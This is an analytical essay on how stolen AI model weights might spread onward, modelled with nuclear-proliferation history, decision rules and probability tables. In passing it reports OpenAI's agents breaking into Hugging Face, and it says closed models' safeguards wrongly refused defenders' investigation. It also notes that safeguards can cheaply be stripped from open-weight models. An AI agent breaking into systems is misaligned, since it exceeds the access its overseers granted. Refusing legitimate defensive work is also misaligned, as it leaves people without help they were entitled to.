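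American companies are among those downloading Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, were using them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined these companies. The House Homeland Security Committee also describes how users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin, which soon makes it impossible to count its holders.

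The committee worries more about misuse than lost sales. It says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a Z.AI model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are correct, criminals are already using published weights in serious attacks, though the bank attacker might have succeeded without the model.

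In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged governments not to ban open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed ones wrongly classified their work as an attack. Nvidia has a financial interest because it sells chips to people who run open-weight models, but the Hugging Face case is a real example of defenders using them.

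### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The November congressional report gives a newer figure, but only for hacking skills. In September, an American developer found that Z.AI's latest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concludes that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in this field. However, a five-month gap is only slightly shorter than that, and the comparison covers one skill, so it doesn't show that the overall gap has changed since May.

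Stealing Mythos Preview in the spring would have given a thief a lead of about five months, at least in hacking, over someone who waited for a comparable model to become free to download. The lead could be longer if the developer kept its best model unreleased, because rivals could not collect answers from it.

The gap may also widen. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely, and Z.AI's flagship could slip into 2027. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. This would slow the spread of later models, but Beijing could not take back weights that people have already downloaded.

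## How should a model of AI races represent the onward spread of a stolen model?

Most formal models of AI races have two players, a leader and a follower, and theft matters in them only because it helps the follower catch up. But China and Pakistan each received nuclear technology and then supplied three more countries. To represent onward spread, a race model therefore needs a third party who might receive the stolen AI model and a holder who decides whether to pass it on.

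### Forty-three studies and no suppliers

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on governing AI. She sorts them into four groups: early attempts to control a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Together they cover the Manhattan Project, the failed 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, deterrence, the IAEA and the regulation of power stations. As she describes them, none discusses why a state that has nuclear technology would give it to another. Her references include nothing by Kroenig, Fuhrmann or Gheorghe.

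The closest work is Ding's study of when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex technology requires close cooperation and much trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. But he studied efforts to make existing arsenals safer, which a supplier can want for its own protection.

Hatz covered publications in English up to August 2025 that make recommendations about AI, so she could have missed a paper on nuclear suppliers that mentioned AI in passing. The gap still matters, because several of the 43 works recommend that governments control AI chips as they control fissile material, and the success of such controls would depend on what the holders of models and chips choose to do. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who made the fullest case for controlling chips, warned that the release of trained weights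 has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

### Third parties in the existing models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, comes closest to a theory that includes third parties. It proposes that rival powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them lasting dominance, and that they cooperate to keep dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states. Stealing a rival's weights is one of the milder steps in the escalating sabotage it describes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think no company could keep out the most capable governments without severely damaging itself, partly because a large share of researchers at American AI companies are Chinese. They regard theft by a rival superpower as less dangerous than public release, after which anyone could use the model to help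 make a biological weapon.

That ranking treats the two events as separate. If the superpower that stole the weights later lost, sold or published them, the theft ranked as tolerable would have caused the spread ranked as intolerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers should keep supplies from rogue actors, but it gives little attention to the possibility that a great power might supply them.

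The race models include even less about third parties. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states decide whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. "Uncontrolled proliferation" is among the shared risks, but no actor in the model chooses to proliferate. RAND's leader–follower model of two economies tracks the gaps between them in technology, use and hardware. It can show hardware holding back the follower, but it has no third party to which the follower could pass anything.

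Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can race ahead or pause while safety research catches up. In their setup, the chance of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, so the risk would not rise if ten more groups obtained the same AI model. That assumption is reasonable if the danger is that the best model escapes human control, but not if the danger is misuse, because a hacking tool is more likely to be misused when ten groups have it than when one does.

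Leakage does appear as a continuous flow in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries. The follower advances through its own research, at rate a, and through findings that reach it from the leader, at a rate δ that is proportional to the leader's lead. If the leader stopped work, the follower would draw level after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × lead / a)

If the leader is ahead by twelve months of the follower's own research, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up when hardly anything leaks. If leakage also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, the follower needs about eight.

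A constant rate of leakage represents a theft of weights poorly, because a theft is a sudden jump. Suppose the follower steals the leader's best model, so that the lead falls to zero, and the leader then continues at twice the speed of the follower's own research. Under the same equations, the leader regains a lead of about four and a half months after half a year, and seven months after a year. A single theft thus closes the gap only temporarily, unless the stolen model also speeds up the follower's research, as an AI that can do much of the work of AI researchers might.

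In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives a reason why leakage could slow a race. In an invented scenario, three competing companies get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to that pace. Companies that expected rivals to steal everything immediately would have a similar reason to slow down. A one-sided theft has no such effect, because the thief keeps its own findings to itself. Gan mentions only as a caveat that published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

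The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that espionage will make races more dangerous. A leader who is comfortably ahead has time to work on safety, but espionage shrinks the lead and makes the competitors more hostile. None of these works covers what happens after the follower has what it stole.

### Which nuclear variables carry over?

Kroenig's account of *motive*, in which strong states have the most to lose by sharing, also applies to stolen models if strength is measured by computing hardware instead of military power. A holder with many data centres gains a lot from having a stolen model to itself, while one with few chips gives up little by sharing because it cannot exploit the model at scale. The most likely suppliers would be governments or groups with little computing power and a quarrel with the model's owner.

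Money is also a motive for spreading a stolen model. A. Q. Khan's buyers could not be sure he was genuine. The seller of an AI model could let a buyer question it before paying, which would remove much of that doubt. But each buyer can resell the file immediately, so the price should fall quickly.

A *common enemy* helps to predict who would receive a private copy of a stolen model, but a careful supplier would face a greater risk than France did when it gave Israel nuclear assistance. France had to trust Israel for years not to share what it learned, whereas a friendly government could forward a stolen model to the supplier's enemies within hours. A supplier that cares who ends up with the model would do better to run it on its own machines and give friendly governments remote access, much as a promise of nuclear protection leaves the weapons with their owner.

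*Outside pressure* stopped South Korea because the country relied on American troops and reactors. The AI equivalent is to threaten the supply of chips and access to foreign data centres. This would work on governments that depend on them but hardly at all on criminals. Someone must also identify who passed the model on, which gets harder as the number of holders grows. Companies might help by planting hidden marks that distinguish copies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest that companies claim, truthfully or not, that their weights contain concealed weaknesses, so that thieves hesitate to rely on stolen copies.

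*Disloyal insiders* are the part of the nuclear case that applies best to AI models. Khan needed a network to fill Libya's order, whereas an official at the agency that stole a model would need to copy only one file. Every new holder, with its own employees, contractors and rivalries, therefore risks leaks by its own staff, as the original company did. Some would leak for money and others, as *Superintelligence Strategy* points out, because they believe the technology should be free.

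*Absorption* differs for weights and for the methods used to build the next model. Weights are close to ready for use, so the shortage of skilled engineers that ruined Libya's programme would matter much less, though a holder still needs chips and people to run them. A RAND report on protecting the methods, or "algorithmic insights", describes them as scattered across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. That makes them harder to guard than weights, but also harder to pass on in full, as with centrifuge know-how. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still erase a substantial part of a leader's lead. A race model should let weights and methods spread separately, with weights moving quickly and methods slowly.

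Nuclear smuggling is a poor guide to the *detection* of stolen models. Khan's customers needed ships, warehouses and magnets, and intelligence agencies found some of these. Copying a file leaves traces only on the computers involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, so nobody has a record from which to estimate how thieves behave. A large data centre is easier to see than a copy, so most monitoring proposals concentrate on chips.

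*Recall* does not carry over to stolen models at all. A model is as easy to copy as the Tinners' files, and Switzerland could not be sure it had destroyed every copy of those files. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. It proposes using special hardware to protect the weights from theft.

### When does a holder pass the model on?

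The rest of this model is an illustration with invented numbers. A holder passes a stolen model on if

G > L + d × P

G is what it gains, either money or trouble for a rival. L is the advantage it loses by no longer having the model to itself. P is the punishment if someone identifies it as the source, and d is the chance of that. The right-hand side omits the cost of copying, which is close to zero.

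| Holder | G | L | d | P | L + d × P | Passes it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with many data centres | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | No |
| State with few chips, hostile to the owner | 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| The same state, dependent on the owner's allies for chips | 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 60 | 21 | No |
| Criminal group | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 50 | 7.5 | Yes |
| First state again, once several others have the model | 10 | 5 | 0.15 | 20 | 8 | Yes |

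The last row shows how one careless holder makes careful holders more likely to pass the model on. A careful holder keeps the model to itself while copies are rare. Once others have copies, the holder has less advantage to lose by sharing, and the owner finds it harder to tell whose copy leaked.

Falling prices discourage further sales. If the criminal group could sell its first copy for 10 but the second for only 5, because the first buyer had also started selling, it would stop after one sale. A holder that wants to hurt the owner has no reason to stop, since each extra copy does more damage. The old dispute over whether nuclear suppliers want money or want to weaken a rival therefore matters for stolen models too, because the thieves' motive affects both whether a model spreads and how far.

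The stolen model's age also matters. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a leading company that stopped all research while its rivals continued saw its relative capability fall rapidly. A thief who can run a stolen model but cannot improve it is in the same position. Both L and the price a buyer would pay shrink as newer models appear, so a thief who wants money should sell early, while one who wants a lead would lose less by sharing the longer it waits.

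### From one holder to many

If each holder passes the model to R others on average, the expected number of holders, counting the thief, grows with each round as 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. If R is below one, the total approaches 1/(1 − R). If R is one or more, it keeps growing until everyone who wants the model has it.

| R | After two rounds | After four rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
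| 0.36 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 13 | No limit |

Kroenig's table of nuclear recipients gives an R of 0.5, or 0.36 counting only the transfers that a government probably approved. The four recipients that went on to build nuclear weapons averaged 1.5. These four are arguably the better match for thieves of model weights, because they had something that worked. But building nuclear weapons is much harder than copying a file, so the four also had capable institutions that a typical thief might lack.

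The nuclear record does not show whether R is above or below one. The statistical range for a recipient's chance of becoming a supplier is about 2 to 48 per cent. If each supplier helps three others, as China and Pakistan each did, R could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.4.

Averages also hide how uneven such chains are, since only two of Kroenig's twelve recipients passed anything on. Suppose, then, that an average of 1.5 comes from a half chance that a holder keeps the model and a half chance that it supplies three others. In half of all cases the thief never passes it on, and the number of holders stays at one. The chance q that the chain eventually dies out satisfies

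q = ½ + ½ × q³

which gives about 62 per cent. An expected total of 13 after four rounds is therefore an average of many harmless outcomes and a few very bad ones. A planner who looked at a handful of past thefts could easily see only the harmless kind.

The length of a round matters as much as R. The Soviet Union, China and Pakistan took 9, 23 and 13 years to become suppliers. A stolen model is a file, so a round could last weeks, and how long the model is worth having is more likely to limit its spread. Suppose a comparable model becomes free to download about five months after the theft, roughly the lag seen for hacking skills. If each round takes two months, only two fit into that time, and an R of 1.5 gives about five holders instead of 13.

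This limit applies much less to the harm a stolen model can do than to the thief's advantage over others. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out, though defenders may have improved in the meantime. A race model that represents only who is ahead would treat an old stolen model as worthless, even though terrorists could still use it.

### Public release

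Public release ends the counting of holders, since anyone can then have the model. It can happen by choice, or because thieves steal from the thief. If each of n holders has a constant yearly rate h of releasing or losing the model to the public, the chance that it is public within t years is

1 − e^(−h × n × t)

With a rate of 10 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Holders | Public within five months | Public within two years |
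|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 18% |
| 2 | 8% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 55% |
| 13 | 42% | 93% |

If an equally good open-weight model will appear in five months anyway, only the middle column matters, and four holders bring the date forward in about one case in seven. The right-hand column applies if nobody plans to release an open-weight model with the same abilities, or if the lag between closed and open models grows.

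The holders' release rates add up, so the most careless holder can matter more than the number of holders. Three careful governments at 2 per cent a year would give an 11 per cent chance of release in two years. Adding a criminal group at 40 per cent a year would raise that to 60 per cent. Whether theft by a rival superpower is tolerable, as *Superintelligence Strategy* holds, therefore depends on how well that superpower guards the model and whom it shares it with. At 1 per cent a year, a single superpower would have about a 2 per cent chance of losing control of the model within two years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would be about 18 per cent.

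The leak of Meta's LLaMA gives a little evidence about h, but the researchers who had the model had little reason to guard it, and a government that had stolen a secret model would be far more careful. Stolen hacking tools are a closer match. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction tools taken from the US National Security Agency. The auction drew hardly any bids, and the group published many of the tools for free the next April. Within about ten weeks, other hackers had used one of them in two of the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Western governments blamed one attack on North Korea and the other on Russia.

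### Is it worth attacking the thief?

A government that attacked a nuclear programme could hope to destroy the only plant. Suppose a stolen model will do its owner 40 points of harm if the thief uses it, and attacking the thief will do the owner 10. The attack is worthwhile if its chance of working is more than one in four. If it works only while the thief holds the only stolen copy, and the thief makes its first onward transfer after two months on average, that chance falls below a quarter after about 2.8 months. With an average wait of 15 years, as for the three nuclear suppliers, the owner would have about 21 years to attack.

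The slow discoveries at Fireworks AI and in the SolarWinds attack suggest that the owner may not know about the theft that soon. Even 2.8 months is generous, because a thief can easily hide a spare copy on the first day. After that, bombing could destroy buildings and kill engineers but not remove the model.

Onward spread makes protection before a theft more valuable. Suppose each holder does the owner 10 points of harm, and better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 10 per cent. The improvement prevents 2 points of expected harm a year if a theft leads to two holders on average, and 13 points if it leads to 13. Later holders will probably do less damage than the first, with an older model and fewer chips, which would make the difference smaller but not reverse it.

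"Protection" can mean locks and background checks, or arresting hackers and sabotaging their computers before they succeed. In principle, a government could even attack a country that it expected to steal its AI model. The earlier a government acts, the weaker its evidence, and in the models of preventive war already described, governments that act on suspicion sometimes attack countries that were doing nothing. The pressure to act on suspicion grows if theft is quick and irreversible.

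Good security could make war more likely by removing theft as an alternative. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes this dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rivals will keep pace if their spies can get in, but if they can't, the rivals may fear permanent inferiority and attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach a similar view and propose security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees but not a superpower. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes instead that all sides should hold back from the race.

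Onward spread weakens the case for security that a superpower can breach, because the superpower would not be the last to get the model. A rival that can neither keep up nor safely attack might also publish the model it has stolen so that nobody has a lead. In the terms used above, this rival's G is large and its L is small.

It is uncertain how likely war over AI is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and finds it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But it says governments might still take the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that a leading country bind itself not to abuse its advantage, which could keep its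 rivals from becoming afraid enough to fight. This resembles the commitment problem in nuclear bargaining, and the paper accepts that a rival sure of the leader's bad intentions would be hard to reassure.

### When hardware is the bottleneck

Some uses of a stolen model require more than a copy of it, contrary to what the argument against attacking a thief assumes. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), anyone who wanted to automate forbidden research would, under most plausible regimes, need both the weights of a capable model and unmonitored chips. If those chips are scarce, destroying them stops the research, wherever the copies are.

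Let u be the share of the harm that depends on large data centres within the attacker's reach. An attack removes that share even if the whole world has a copy of the model. If the harm is 40 points and the attacker loses 10 points by striking, the earlier conclusion reverses when u is above a quarter, and striking after a theft is worthwhile however far the model has spread.

The figures on computing power give some support to a high u. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. It also cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which have the specialised chips. Most potential recipients of a stolen model therefore could not run it for millions of users or set it to months of research. For this reason, *Superintelligence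 Strategy* proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and chips that switch off outside approved places.

Gomes also reports evidence against relying on this. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, which is few compared with the largest data centres but plenty for a group that only wants to use a model. Compressed versions of smaller models already run on ordinary computers.

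The price of running an AI system as good as the early ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that fall came from newer, smaller models reaching the same level, which does not make a large stolen model cheaper to run. The figure therefore overstates how quickly the bottleneck would ease for a stolen model. Hardware costs are a better guide, and they fall by about 30 per cent a year, so running the same model would still cost about half as much after two years. The stolen model would remain expensive to run while free alternatives became cheap, which is another reason for its value to fall.

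The reversal also depends on the kind of harm and on who stole the model. Automated research needs enormous computing power, so u is high. Planning one cyberattack or getting advice on a weapon needs very little, so u is close to zero and attacking a data centre would achieve almost nothing. A nuclear-armed power with many data centres could make the attacker lose far more than 10 points, while a very poor country could do little harm with the model. The case for attacking after a theft is therefore strongest against a country in between, with no nuclear weapons and a few large data centres that satellites can find. Iraq was in roughly that position with its reactor in 1981.

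Most governments would try gentler methods before bombing, such as cutting off chips or cloud computing. This also reduces u, and the thief's suppliers are easier to find than its copies of the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Both might be possible for a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, but not for a model on a hidden disk.

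Controls on chips have drawbacks as well. Gomes argues that restricting access to open models without offering supervised alternatives pushes users towards smugglers, unapproved tools and providers beyond the reach of regulators. The argument concerns countries and firms that want AI for ordinary purposes, and it applies less to a thief, who would refuse supervision anyway. But it suggests that broad restrictions could create more customers for stolen models, which would raise G in the decision rule.

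### The case against the analogy

Many critics think nuclear comparisons mislead, and Hatz collects their objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments controlled the bomb from the beginning. AI is software, improves quickly and is hard to detect, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

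The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology seriously weakens the model of spread. Only about twenty states ever sought a nuclear weapon, but almost any business could use a good AI model, so there are far more potential buyers than Khan ever had. There are also far more legitimate sellers, and a customer who can download a nearly equal model for free has little reason to deal with criminals. More buyers would raise R and more legitimate sellers would lower it, and we can't tell from nuclear history which effect is larger. The objection also makes punishment less plausible, because cutting ties with a large AI producer could hurt much of a country's own economy, whereas cutting ties with a nuclear supplier meant losing only some trade.

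Some writers compare AI to cryptography rather than nuclear technology. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and largely gave up, because the software spread too easily. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) uses this precedent to argue that open-weight models and experts who move between countries will make AI controls largely ineffective over time. Cryptography is a better guide than uranium to how fast software spreads, but a worse guide to whether the spread is dangerous. Encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a model that finds weaknesses in other people's computers can also help attackers.

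Hatz replies that most of the studies she reviewed do not depend on nuclear technology and AI being alike. They use nuclear history for its concepts and for warnings about what failed, and it is useful to learn that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. That defence works for the decision rule, because one can ask what a holder gains, what it gives up and who could punish it for both a centrifuge and a computer file, and trace how the answers differ.

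The nuclear cases cannot be used to estimate how many times someone will copy a file, because there are only twelve recipients and most were governments that took years to build anything. A race model should therefore treat R, h and the length of a round as unknown and try a wide range of values, including some above one. Better estimates would have to come from things that spread as files do, and the closest are stolen hacking tools, leaked software and the few model leaks so far. In each case, researchers would need to know how many people held the item before it became public. Usually only the public release is visible, as it was with the Shadow Brokers.
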